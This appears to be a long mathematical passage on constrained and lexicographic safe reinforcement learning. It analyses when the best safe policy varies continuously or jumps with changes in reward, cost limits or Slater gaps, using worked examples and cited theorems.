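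A concave function is continuous in the interior of the region where it is finite. Here the limits are in the interior when we can lower them slightly and still have a safe policy, which is Slater's condition again. So when only the limits vary, V is continuous wherever a strictly safe policy exists, and the proof does not use hemicontinuity.

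## Why the best safe policy can jump while the safe set stays fixed

Many safety limits do not depend on the reward. A delivery robot's speed limit, for example, is the same whether its owner values fast or quiet deliveries. If only the reward changes, the safe set stays the same and the best safe value varies continuously. The chosen policy can still jump, because the set S of best safe policies is not always lower hemicontinuous.

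### The three-action example, solved

Without the cost limit, always taking B earns 2, more than any other policy. It remains the only optimal policy as long as B's reward is above 1, the reward of A.

The limit requires p(A) + 2p(B) ≤ 0.2. The expected reward is also p(A) + 2p(B), so every policy that reaches the limit earns 0.2, and no safe policy earns more. The best safe policies therefore form the whole edge between "choose A with probability 0.2, otherwise wait" and "choose B with probability 0.1, otherwise wait".

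Now let the reward of B be β and keep the other two rewards fixed. Expected reward is linear, so we only need to compare the three corners of the safe triangle, whose expected rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.1β.

| Reward of B | Best safe policies | Best safe value |
|---|---|---|
| β < 2 | A with probability 0.2 | 0.2 |
| β = 2 | the whole edge | 0.2 |
| β > 2 | B with probability 0.1 | 0.1β |

If β rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the best safe value rises from 0.2 to 0.201. The best policy stops taking A, starts taking B, and waits with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The total variation distance between the two policies is ½(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2.

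The limit created this tie. Without the limit, the best action is the one with the highest reward. Because waiting earns and costs nothing, the best use of the allowance is the action with the highest reward per unit of cost, and at β = 2 both A and B earn 1 per unit. The limit also removed the tie at β = 1, where the two actions have equal rewards but A earns twice as much per unit of cost.

The best safe value is V(β) = max(0.2, 0.1β), which has a kink at β = 2. Its slope is the probability of taking B, which is 0 below the kink and 0.1 above it. So the policy jumps at β = 2, even though V is continuous there.

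### Lower hemicontinuity fails at every tie

S is not lower hemicontinuous at β = 2, because for β > 2 it contains no policy close to "A with probability 0.2". Lower hemicontinuity fails in the same way at every tie between different occupancy measures.

**Theorem.** Suppose the set of safe occupancy measures is compact and does not depend on the reward. Then the set of best safe occupancy measures is lower hemicontinuous at a reward r if and only if it contains exactly one element at r.

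*Proof.* If the best safe occupancy measure at r is unique, the corollary to the maximum theorem gives continuity. Now suppose that ω₁ and ω₂ are different and both optimal at r. Write r·ω for Σ r(s, a) ω(s, a), let u = ω₁ − ω₂, and change the reward to r + εu for some ε > 0. Let ω be any best safe occupancy measure for the new reward. It does at least as well as ω₁ under r + εu and no better than ω₁ under r, so u·ω ≥ u·ω₁. Subtracting u·ω₂ from both sides gives

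u·(ω − ω₂) ≥ u·(ω₁ − ω₂) = |u|²,

where |u| is the Euclidean length of u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |ω − ω₂| ≥ |u|. So however small ε is, every new optimum is at least as far from ω₂ as ω₁ is.

The proof also shows that no tie-breaking rule can prevent the jump. Whichever tied occupancy measure an optimiser returns at r, some arbitrarily small change in the reward moves its choice by at least the distance to the farthest other tied measure.

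For linear programs, Daniilidis and colleagues prove a similar equivalence when the constraint coefficients change. The optimal set is lower hemicontinuous, relative to the problems that have an optimum, exactly where the optimum is unique. They also cite the classical result for changes to all the data at once, which also requires the feasible set to be lower hemicontinuous. The proof above shows that changing the reward alone can cause a jump.

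### A jump does not make the policy unsafe

When the safe set is fixed, the policies before and after a jump both belong to it, so the distance between them is at most the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two safe policies. In the three-action example, the diameter is 0.2, and the jump at β = 2 is that large. Without the limit, the policy jumps from always A to always B at β = 1, a distance of 1. A limit of 0.02 would reduce the jump at β = 2 to 0.02.

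The diameter of the safe set is a useful bound on the jump only when the limit forces all safe policies to be similar. If a driver may use either of two equally safe roads, the safe set has diameter 1, and the best policy can jump from one road to the other.

The guarantee covers only the costs in the model. "A with probability 0.2" has a 20 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 1, and "B with probability 0.1" has a 10 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 2. Both have an expected cost of 0.2, but the worst outcome is twice as costly under the second policy. If that matters, the designer needs another limit.

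It also concerns only the two endpoints. Averaging the old and new action probabilities to soften the jump can produce an unsafe policy even if both original policies are safe, as in the earlier two-step task. A controller that moves gradually between them should average their occupancy measures instead.

Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty removes even the guarantee for the endpoints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that, under Slater's condition, some penalty weight makes every best safe occupancy measure also optimal in the unconstrained MDP whose reward is the original reward minus the weighted cost. If the objective is strictly concave, the two problems have the same solution, but if it is linear, the penalised problem can have additional solutions.

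Suppose B's reward is 2.2. The only best safe policy takes B with probability 0.1, and the matching penalty is 1.1 per unit of cost. After the penalty, waiting and B are both worth 0 and A is worth −0.1, so always taking B is also optimal in the penalised problem. If B's reward rises to 2.21 and the penalty stays at 1.1, always taking B becomes the only optimum, with an expected cost ten times the limit. If the designer keeps the limit instead of the penalty, the best safe policy does not change.

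### Xu's discontinuity results

For MDPs without a limit on total cost, Xu proves in Proposition 2.9 that ties between actions cause jumps. Suppose finitely many actions, including a₁ and a₂, are optimal in state s₀ under reward r₀. If a rule assigns a deterministic optimal policy to every reward and chooses a₁ in s₀ under r₀, then the rule is discontinuous at r₀. Proving this requires rewards arbitrarily close to r₀ for which a₂ is the only optimal action in s₀.

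Changing a reward in one place can alter action values throughout the MDP. Xu avoids tracing these effects by choosing the new action values first and then finding a reward that produces them.

1. Let Q₀ be the optimal action values for r₀. Choose a continuous function φ with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 at (s₀, a₂) and 0 at every other optimal action in s₀. This is the bump. For ε > 0, set Q_ε(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + εφ(s, a).

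2. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

   r_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q_ε(s′, a′).

   By construction, Q_ε satisfies the Bellman equation for r_ε. That equation has only one solution, so Q_ε gives the optimal action values for r_ε.

3. Check that the reward has changed only a little. The first term on the right has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so ‖r_ε − r₀‖ ≤ (1 + γ)ε.

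4. Compare the actions in s₀. Under Q_ε, a₂ leads every other formerly optimal action by ε. It also leads each formerly suboptimal action by at least as much as before, since the bump is nowhere higher than at a₂.

So a₂ is the only optimal action in s₀ under r_ε for every ε > 0. The chosen action at r₀ is a₁, even though r_ε converges to r₀ as ε → 0.

In a finite MDP, φ can be 1 at (s₀, a₂) and 0 everywhere else. The construction then raises the reward of a₂ in s₀ by ε. Because s₀ is now worth ε more, the construction also lowers the reward of each state-action pair by γε times the probability that the pair leads to s₀, which keeps every other action value the same. For example, if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a pair that always leads to s₀ loses 0.009.

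Xu's bound in step 3 can be tightened slightly. Neither term decreases, and the second is subtracted, so the reward changes by at most ε in either direction. The proposition also holds with infinitely many tied actions. If φ has its only peak at (s₀, a₂) and falls off with distance from it, a₂ still becomes the only optimal action in s₀.

Proposition 2.10 considers a rule that randomises equally among all optimal actions. If m actions tie in s₀, each has probability 1/m under r₀. Under r_ε, a₂ has probability 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

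½[(1 − 1/m) + (m − 1)/m] = (m − 1)/m.

The jump is ½ for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. No other way of randomising at the tie guarantees a smaller jump, because at least one of the m tied actions must have probability at most 1/m. If a small change in the reward favours that action, the policy moves by at least 1 − 1/m.

The propositions do not account for ties created by a limit on total cost. In the three-action example at β = 2, the action values without the limit are 0, 1 and 2, so no actions tie and the propositions predict no jump.

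### How much the reward can change before the policy does

When no other policy ties with the best one, we can calculate how much rewards can change without changing the best policy. Without a cost limit, the best policy stays the same if every reward changes by less than the earlier bound, g(1−γ)/2. Here g is the action gap, the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions across all states. For g = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every reward can change by any amount less than 0.005.

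This bound is exact in some MDPs. Suppose two actions lead to separate loops in which the agent stays forever. If every reward in the better loop falls by η and every reward in the other rises by η, the gap shrinks by 2η/(1−γ). In other MDPs the bound is stricter than necessary. If both actions return the agent to the same state, future rewards affect them equally, and each reward can change by almost g/2, or 0.05 with the same numbers. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) point out in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* that a near-tie in an irrelevant state can make the gap tiny, and they suggest measuring the gap only over states that matter, such as those the policy visits.

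With a cost limit, the corresponding condition uses the *normal cone* of an occupancy measure ω:

N(ω) = { r : r·(ω − ω′) ≥ 0 for every safe ω′ }.

The cone N(ω) contains exactly the rewards for which ω is a best safe occupancy measure, so ω stays optimal as long as the reward stays in the cone. In a linear program, the condition for a unique optimum is that the objective lies in the interior of the cone (*Pooled Inverse Optimization*, 2026).

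Under Slater's condition, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every reward in the cone is a sum of three kinds of terms:

- potential shaping, which changes the return of every policy by the same amount;
- non-negative multiples of the costs whose limits ω exactly reaches;
- non-positive rewards for state-action pairs that ω never uses.

For "B with probability 0.1" in the three-action example, potential shaping adds the same number to all three rewards, the relevant costs are 0, 1 and 2, and the unused action is A. The cone therefore consists of the rewards with

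r(B) − 2r(A) + r(wait) ≥ 0 and r(B) ≥ r(wait).

When B's reward is 2.2, the left side of the first inequality is 0.2. If the reward for waiting stays at 0, changing the rewards of A and B by η each reduces the left side by at most 3η, so each can change by almost 0.067. If the reward for waiting can change too, the reduction can reach 4η, so the tolerance falls to 0.05.

The tolerance can also be calculated by comparing corners. If every reward changes by at most η, the comparison between ω and ω′ changes by at most η Σ |ω(s, a) − ω′(s, a)|. The best corner therefore remains optimal until η reaches its lead r·(ω − ω′) divided by this sum, for the neighbouring corner where the ratio is smallest. For B's reward of 2.2, this gives:

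| Cost limit | Closest rival | Tolerated change in every reward | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | always A | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | A with probability 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | A with probability 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In this example, adding the limit makes the policy more sensitive to the reward but makes the jump smaller. Tightening the limit more reduces the jump again without changing the tolerance, because the lead and the distance between the corners shrink in proportion. The lead in expected reward is therefore a poor measure of stability on its own.

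A limit can also make the policy less sensitive to changes in reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent has two actions and may take the second with probability at most ¾. Once it reaches that limit, raising the reward of the second action doesn't change its policy. The cone contains every such increase because it includes all non-negative multiples of the cost.

Normal cones also appear in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the rewards that make a demonstrator's behaviour optimal as the part of the normal cone where rewards are non-negative and sum to one. When the cone is wide, the same behaviour is optimal for many different rewards, which helps stability but makes the reward harder to infer.

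### Are ties rare?

Exact ties almost never happen if we draw the reward for each state and action at random from a continuous distribution. A tie is then as unlikely as drawing exactly 2 for the reward of B.

Several theorems support this objection. M. K. Fort proved that an upper hemicontinuous correspondence with non-empty compact values in a metric space is lower hemicontinuous at a generic parameter, meaning at every parameter in some countable intersection of dense open sets. When the safe set is fixed, the set of best safe occupancy measures is lower hemicontinuous only at rewards where it has one element, so a generic reward has a unique optimum.

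A generic set can still have probability zero, so a claim about probability needs a separate argument. Bolte, Daniilidis and Lewis (2009), in *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization*, give such an argument for linear objectives on any fixed compact convex set. The best value is a convex function of the objective because it is a maximum of linear functions. The optimum is unique exactly where this function is differentiable, which is almost everywhere because the function is convex. In the three-action example, the only exception as β varies is the kink at β = 2. Bolte and colleagues also show that if finitely many polynomial inequalities define the set, then for a generic objective the unique optimum moves smoothly under small changes to the objective.

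*Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), a paper on the chemical reactions in cells, notes that optima on a polytope tie only when the objective is perpendicular to an edge, and that every point on that edge is then optimal. A polytope has finitely many edges, so the objectives that produce ties lie in finitely many hyperplanes, which have total volume zero. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) studies infinite-dimensional spaces of objectives, where there is no ordinary notion of volume. It gives conditions under which objectives with a unique optimum are typical in both a topological and a measure-theoretic sense.

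These theorems concern a single reward, but a jump involves a change from one reward to another. In the three-action example, neither 1.99 nor 2.01 produces a tie, yet their best policies differ. The hyperplanes of ties separate the regions where different policies are optimal, so a reward that changes continuously from one region to another must cross at least one hyperplane.

Near-ties also have positive probability. If β is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, it has a 5 per cent chance of being within 0.05 of the tie. Near-ties become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. If 1,000 plans have independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second best is about 0.001.

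Many rewards do not come from a continuous distribution. A pass-or-fail reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct solutions tie without discounting. Discounting breaks ties between solutions of different lengths but leaves near-ties. If γ = 0.999 and the reward comes at the end, a correct solution that takes 1,000 steps is worth about 0.368, and one that takes 1,001 steps is worth about 0.0004 less. Xu argues that ties and near-ties are common in reasoning tasks because a problem often has several valid solutions. This is plausible, but he does not measure how common they are, and his perturbation experiments on language models do not settle the question.

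Cost limits can also produce ties systematically. Suppose a delivery company earns a fixed amount per kilometre and its accident risk is also proportional to distance. If the company limits the total risk, every policy that uses the whole allowance earns the same amount, whichever routes it takes. The three-action example has this structure at β = 2, where each action's reward equals its cost.

Adding a small random number to each reward breaks such ties with probability one but does not make the choice stable. If we add independent noise from the same symmetric continuous distribution to each of the three rewards at β = 2, the best safe policy is equally likely to use A or B. Repeating the optimisation with new noise can therefore change the policy by 0.2.

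A designer who has a reason to prefer one of the tied policies can add a bonus for it instead. Xu's examples are a small penalty for verbosity and a small bonus for correct formatting. To be reliable, the bonus has to be large compared with the errors in the reward. If each of the three rewards may be wrong by up to η, a bonus for B at β = 2 has to exceed 4η to guarantee that the best safe policy uses B rather than A.

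## When the safe set itself moves with the reward

If the safe set is fixed, a small change in the reward changes the best safe value only a little. In many designs the safe set is not fixed, because the signal that people adjust or learn also determines which policies the agent may choose. For example, a hospital might tell a delivery robot to choose the fastest of the policies that minimise an estimate of the harm it causes. When the hospital revises the estimate, the set of least harmful policies changes, and the fastest policy in the new set may be completely different from the old choice. Whether the best safe value still varies continuously depends on how the design turns the signal into a constraint.

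### Strict priority

Let G(π, θ) be a safety score, such as the expected return from a learned safety reward, and let M(θ) be the highest score that any policy reaches. Strict priority permits only the policies with that score,

F(θ) = { π : G(π, θ) = M(θ) },

and then picks the one with the highest task return J. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call such a policy lexicographically optimal. The order works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They argue that it suits designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but do not know in advance how much safety the environment allows. A fixed cost limit requires that knowledge.

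Here the safe set is a set of maximisers. If G is continuous and the policy space is compact, then F is upper hemicontinuous with compact values by the maximum theorem, but it need not be lower hemicontinuous. As θ approaches θ₀, any excess of the best task value over V(θ₀) therefore shrinks to zero, but the best task value can stay far below V(θ₀).

In the earlier factory example, let harm be the emissions θx, with θ ≥ 0, and let profit be x. Strict priority then has the same effect as an emissions limit of zero. The factory runs at full level when θ = 0 but shuts down when θ is positive, so an arbitrarily small safety signal overrides the task policy.

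This matters even though ties are rare, because under strict priority the task reward affects the choice of policy only at ties. If a single occupancy measure has the highest safety score, every permitted policy earns the same task return, so the second stage changes nothing. If several tie, the earlier theorem on ties applies to the safety score, and F is not lower hemicontinuous when that score can change in any direction. Almost every linear score has a unique maximum, so under strict priority the task reward has no effect for almost every safety signal.

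An algorithm that learns from samples cannot detect exact ties, so Skalse and colleagues add a tolerance τ. Their value-based algorithm estimates the value of each action for each objective. In every state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within τ of the best and looks among them for the highest task value. They prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is positive but smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, where the difference is zero, but the argument also works if τ is below the smallest non-zero difference.

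Skalse and colleagues describe this condition as "quite strong", since designers generally cannot work out the upper bound in advance. The discontinuity also prevents any single τ from working for all problems near a tie. If two actions differ in safety value by 0.001, τ has to be below 0.001, and if a revised safety reward reduces the difference to 0.0001, τ has to be below 0.0001. Shrinking τ during training is also risky, because if it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the algorithm can reject an action that is truly tied for safest.

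For an arbitrary τ, they prove the weaker result that, in the limit, the policy's return falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1−γ) on each of the first two objectives. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, that is a loss of up to 1. The guarantee does not extend to a third objective, because the tolerance may admit actions that are nearly as good on the first two but arbitrarily bad on the third.

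One of their experiments uses a grid in which the agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering unsafe squares. At each step the agent has a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. The value-based lexicographic algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward. Strict priority alone doesn't explain this result, since two policy-gradient algorithms with the same priorities earned the most reward there.

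### Priority with slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduce a model that allows a small loss on the first objective in order to improve the second. They consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out a large saving in exchange for a minimal risk. With slack δ > 0, the permitted set becomes

F_δ(θ) = { π : G(π, θ) ≥ M(θ) − δ }.

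In the factory, the least possible harm is 0 for every θ ≥ 0, so the constraint is θx ≤ δ. For positive θ, the most profitable permitted level is

x = min(1, δ/θ).

As with the positive emissions limit in the earlier example, the level now varies continuously. It changes fastest just above θ = δ, where its slope has size 1/δ, or 100 for δ = 0.01. If θ rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the level falls from 1 to about 0.91. Halving the slack would double the steepest slope.

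This works whenever the score is concave, because the safest option is itself strictly feasible once there is slack.

**Theorem.** Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set of options. Suppose G(x, θ) is jointly continuous and concave in x for each θ. Then for every δ > 0, the correspondence F_δ is continuous with non-empty compact values.

*Proof.* The maximum theorem, applied to the fixed set X, shows that M is continuous. The inequality G(x, θ) ≥ M(θ) − δ therefore defines a closed graph, and since X is compact, F_δ is upper hemicontinuous with compact values. For lower hemicontinuity at θ₀, let x̂ be an option with the highest score at θ₀. It exceeds the required score M(θ₀) − δ by δ, so Slater's condition holds with ζ = δ. The earlier theorem on Slater's condition, with −G as the convex cost and δ − M(θ) as the continuous limit, then gives lower hemicontinuity at θ₀.

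In a finite MDP, the safety return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the theorem applies with X as the polytope of occupancy measures. The designer needs no separate evidence that a strictly safe policy exists, because the slack guarantees it. "Safe" here means that a policy's safety return is close to the best available, which may still be poor.

The same mixing argument bounds how far the permitted set moves. Suppose the score changes from G to G′ by at most η at every point, so that the best score also changes by at most η. Take any x in the old permitted set and mix in a share t of x̂. Then

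G′(xₜ) ≥ G(xₜ) − η ≥ M − (1 − t)δ − η ≥ M′ − (1 − t)δ − 2η,

where M′ is the new best score. If 2η ≤ δ, the share t = 2η/δ is enough to make xₜ permitted under G′. The permitted set therefore moves by at most 2η/δ times the diameter of X. If the task return is linear in x and its values span a range R, the best task value changes by at most 2ηR/δ.

For instance, suppose the safety reward changes by at most 0.001 at each step and γ = 0.9. The safety return then changes by at most η = 0.01. With a slack of 0.5, the best task value changes by at most 4 per cent of its range, but with a slack of 0.02, the same bound means it could change by the entire range.

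People often express slack as a percentage. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who wants to take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible trip. Skalse and colleagues also suggest a proportional tolerance for problems where the scale of the reward is unknown. A percentage works for travel times, which are never close to zero, but fails in the factory, where the least possible harm is zero. Twenty per cent more than zero is still zero, so the factory shuts down as soon as θ becomes positive. A proportional rule therefore also needs a fixed minimum slack.

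Slack does not remove ties in the task reward, so the chosen policy can still jump at one.

### Slack at every decision

The theorem assumes that the agent may use its slack anywhere in the task and may randomise. Planning algorithms often enforce slack separately in each state, which is simpler but loses the continuity.

Wray and colleagues compute the action values Q(s, a) for the first objective and drop every action whose value is more than τ below the best in its state. They then optimise the second objective over the remaining actions. To keep the total loss within δ, they set

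τ = (1−γ)δ.

This is because the agent gives up at most τ at the first step, at most γτ at the second when discounted to the start, at most γ²τ at the third, and so on. These losses add up to at most τ/(1−γ) = δ.

Their test problem is a car that can drive itself on some roads. When the driver is attentive, the planner minimises travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds, and then the effort of manual driving. When the driver is tired, it reverses the order. On road maps of ten cities, the method took somewhat longer than optimising a weighted sum of the two costs, and running it on a graphics processor made it up to about 30 times faster. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, by Wray and Zilberstein, extends slack to problems in which the agent cannot observe the full state.

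The rule for τ is conservative. If γ = 0.99, a total slack of 10 seconds leaves 0.1 seconds for each decision. The planner would reject a detour that adds one second at a single junction, even if it is the only detour of the trip. Wray and colleagues say that one can relax the rule in practice. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar view from later work, that ignoring these bounds loses the theoretical guarantees but can still produce a useful algorithm.

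A larger τ makes the rule less conservative but does not make it continuous. Suppose the factory has only two actions, run and idle, and running causes harm θ. A planner that drops actions with harm above τ runs the factory with probability 1 while θ ≤ τ and with probability 0 once θ > τ. Under strict priority, the same jump occurs at θ = 0, so the tolerance only moves the jump. If the tolerance applied to expected harm instead, the factory could run with probability τ/θ when θ > τ.

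Dropping actions can also prevent a learning algorithm from settling. If an action's value is exactly τ below the best action's, small errors in the estimates determine whether the algorithm keeps it. Skalse and colleagues note that the policy might then oscillate forever, although they think this is unlikely.

In their policy-gradient algorithms, Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem of separate thresholds in each state by constraining the whole objective. When optimising a later objective, they require each earlier one to stay within τ of the value already reached. They include τ so that Slater's condition holds, then let it shrink towards zero during training. Since the Slater gap is about τ, the optimisation problem becomes steadily more sensitive as training approaches the strict order.

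Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein also use lexicographic preferences with slack, in their case to combine an agent's task with a penalty for side effects that the agent's model leaves out. They learn this penalty from feedback. If a learned penalty comes first in the order, every correction to it changes the set of policies available for the task, so the slack should be large compared with the corrections the designer expects.

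### Estimated costs and limits

Many designs require C(π) ≤ b but estimate the cost C or the limit b from data. The safe set is then upper hemicontinuous in the estimates, and the set of safe occupancy measures is also lower hemicontinuous if a strictly safe policy exists. The Slater gap determines how much an estimation error can change the set of safe occupancy measures.

Suppose first that the costs are known and every limit falls by Δ. Let ω be a best safe occupancy measure under the old limits, and let ω̂ be a strictly safe one with gap ζ ≥ Δ. Mixing a share t = Δ/ζ of ω̂ into ω lowers every cost to at most b − tζ = b − Δ, so the mixture satisfies the new limits. Its return is (1 − t)V(b) + tJ(ω̂), which gives

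V(b) − V(b − Δ) ≤ (Δ/ζ) [V(b) − J(ω̂)] ≤ (R/ζ)Δ,

where R is the range of possible returns. If the limits rise by Δ instead, the same argument starts from the higher limits, where ω̂ has the larger gap ζ + Δ. The best safe value then rises by at most RΔ/(ζ + Δ), which is also at most (R/ζ)Δ.

With R = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the bound is 20Δ. An error of 0.001 in the limit changes the best safe value by at most 0.02, and an error of 0.01 changes it by at most 0.2.

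A machine with two settings reaches this bound. Idling has reward 0 and cost 0.95, running has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit on average cost is 1, so idling leaves a gap of 0.05 below the limit. If the limit falls to 0.99, the machine can run only 80 per cent of the time, and the best safe value falls from 1 to 0.8. At a limit of 0.95 it can only idle, and at any lower limit no policy is safe.

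As the gap approaches zero, the drop becomes steeper. If idling has a cost of 0.999, lowering the limit by 0.001 reduces the best safe value from 1 to 0. If idling has a cost of exactly 1, any reduction in the limit leaves no safe policy.

A small gap does not always make the value this sensitive. In the three-action example with a limit of 0.002, always waiting has a gap of 0.002, and returns range from 0 to 2, so R/ζ is 1,000. But the best safe value equals the limit, so its slope is only 1. The first form of the bound gives the correct slope here because it uses the difference between the best safe return, 0.002, and the return from waiting, 0. So it is worth looking for a strictly safe policy that also earns a good return.

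The slope of V with respect to a limit has another meaning. In the penalised version of the problem, a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 sets the price per unit of cost i. Under Slater's condition, Paternain and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same best value for a suitable choice of multipliers. Comparing the penalised optimum with the strictly safe policy π̂ gives

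V(b) = max over π of [ J(π) + Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − Cᵢ(π)) ] ≥ J(π̂) + ζ Σ λᵢ,

and so

Σ λᵢ ≤ [V(b) − J(π̂)]/ζ ≤ R/ζ.

*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) uses a similar bound to keep a learning algorithm stable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns span at most 1/(1−γ), and each multiplier is kept between 0 and 2/(ζ(1−γ)), twice the bound derived here. After each update, the algorithm moves any multiplier outside this interval back to the nearest endpoint. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.05, the upper endpoint is 4,000. The paper's printed version of Slater's condition omits the limit b, but the bound requires a gap measured from b.

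A small gap ζ can also slow down the computation. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods. The iteration bound grows like 1/√ζ for one earlier method and contains a term that grows like 1/ζ for another. The bound for the paper's own method does not contain ζ.

Errors in the cost function act like errors in the limit. By the earlier bound on excess cost, errors of at most e in the cost of each step and d in the limit add up to at most

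Δ = e/(1−γ) + d.

The estimated safe set therefore lies between the true safe sets for the limits b − Δ and b + Δ, and the bound (R/ζ)Δ still holds. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in each step's cost gives Δ = 0.01.

This bound applies to the best value and does not guarantee that the chosen policy is safe. To guarantee safety, the designer can lower the estimated limit by at least Δ, so that every policy within the lowered limit is truly safe. Lowering it by exactly Δ reduces the best value by at most 2RΔ/ζ, provided that 2Δ ≤ ζ.

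Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build such a margin into Triple-Q, an algorithm that learns while it acts. Triple-Q must keep an expected utility above a required level, and it raises that level by ε. This margin shrinks in proportion to K^(−0.2), apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the planned number of episodes. Their theorem requires enough episodes to keep ε at or below half the Slater gap, so a strictly safe policy still exists under the tighter requirement.

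Wei and colleagues' bound on lost reward grows in proportion to 1/ζ, so it is weaker when the gap ζ is small. Halving the gap also multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 32. At ζ = 0.05, the theorem requires more than three trillion episodes even for the smallest problem. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and the algorithm may need far fewer episodes in practice. The theorem also requires K ≥ e^(1/ζ) for zero constraint violation. Wei and colleagues measure violation as a sum over all episodes, so unusually safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

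### When the estimated safe set is empty

Estimates can make every policy look unsafe. If a truly safe policy has a gap of at least Δ, it remains safe under any estimates with a total error of at most Δ. So if the estimated safe set is empty, either no policy is actually strictly safe or the estimation error exceeds the largest Slater gap. A safety margin can also empty the set, because lowering the limit shrinks the gap.

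The constrained problem has no solution in this case, so the designer needs another rule. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discuss methods that improve a policy in small steps and impose the constraint on each step. When no permitted step satisfies the constraint, as can happen early in training, these methods ignore the reward and reduce only the violation. Yang and colleagues criticise this as overly conservative and inefficient.

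Their alternative, feasible policy iteration, treats each starting state separately. The system is deterministic with finitely many states, and a state s is acceptable if h(s) ≤ 0. A starting state is feasible if some policy keeps the system in acceptable states forever. The algorithm looks for the highest-value policy among those that are safe from every feasible state. Outside the feasible region, it minimises a function that measures how infeasible a state is.

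Strict priority applies here too, but the size of the feasible region does not vary continuously with h, so even upper hemicontinuity can fail. Suppose a robot stands on a ledge with h = 0 and can stay there or jump to a place with h = 100, where it would remain. Only staying is safe. If a revised estimate raises h on the ledge to 0.001, the ledge is no longer a feasible starting state, and the requirement to be safe from every feasible state no longer constrains what the robot does there.

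Yang and colleagues give two example measures of infeasibility: the discounted number of violations, and a measure that depends only on the time until the first violation. Staying and jumping tie on both measures here because each violates the constraint immediately and at every later step. A cost that increases with the size of the violation would distinguish them.

For expected costs, there is a fallback that keeps the safe set continuous. Let m(θ) be the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, and replace the limit with

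b′(θ) = max{ b(θ), m(θ) + δ }.

If the original limit is at least δ above the minimum cost, the rule leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the rule raises the limit to δ above the minimum. The new limit is continuous whenever the cost and the original limit are, and the least costly policy is always at least δ below it. So the set of permitted occupancy measures is never empty and varies continuously. Requiring the exact minimum cost, with δ = 0, would bring back the jumps that occur under strict priority.

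However, this fallback may permit policies that exceed the original limit, and even the least costly policy may be dangerous. In another experiment by Skalse and colleagues, a car had to cross a junction with dense traffic. All the algorithms, including those with an explicit safety constraint, caused about as many collisions as a random agent, though they still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues say the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" because they optimise the second objective when the first is too difficult. When the first objective is avoiding collisions, many designers would prefer the car to stop. A stopping action helps most if evidence from outside the learned model shows that its cost is well below the limit, because it then provides a strictly safe policy whatever the model estimates.

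### Several agents

In some problems, what one agent is allowed to do depends on what the others do. For example, a drone may enter a corridor only if the other drones leave enough room. An equilibrium is then a list of actions, one per agent, in which each agent's action is permitted given the others' actions, and no agent can do better by switching to another permitted action.

Debreu proved in 1952 that such games have equilibria under suitable conditions. The usual version of his theorem assumes that each agent's permitted set is non-empty, compact and convex, that it varies continuously with the others' actions, and that each payoff is continuous and, for example, concave in the agent's own action. Each agent's set of best replies is then convex, and it is upper hemicontinuous by the maximum theorem. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a list of actions in which each is a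 best reply to the others.

Without lower hemicontinuity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two factories on a river choose levels x and y between 0 and 1. The first maximizes x subject to xy ≤ 0. The second may choose any level and tries to match the first, with payoff −(y − x)². If y = 0, the first factory chooses x = 1, and the second then raises y to 1. If y is positive, the first must choose x = 0, and the second then lowers y to 0. So no pair of levels is an equilibrium. The first factory's permitted set is compact, convex and upper hemicontinuous, but it shrinks from [0, 1] to {0} as soon as y becomes positive, so only lower hemicontinuity fails.

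With slack δ, the rule becomes xy ≤ δ, and the first factory's best reply is min(1, δ/y). For δ below 1, x = y = √δ is an equilibrium. If δ = 0.01, both factories run at a tenth of their full level in this equilibrium.

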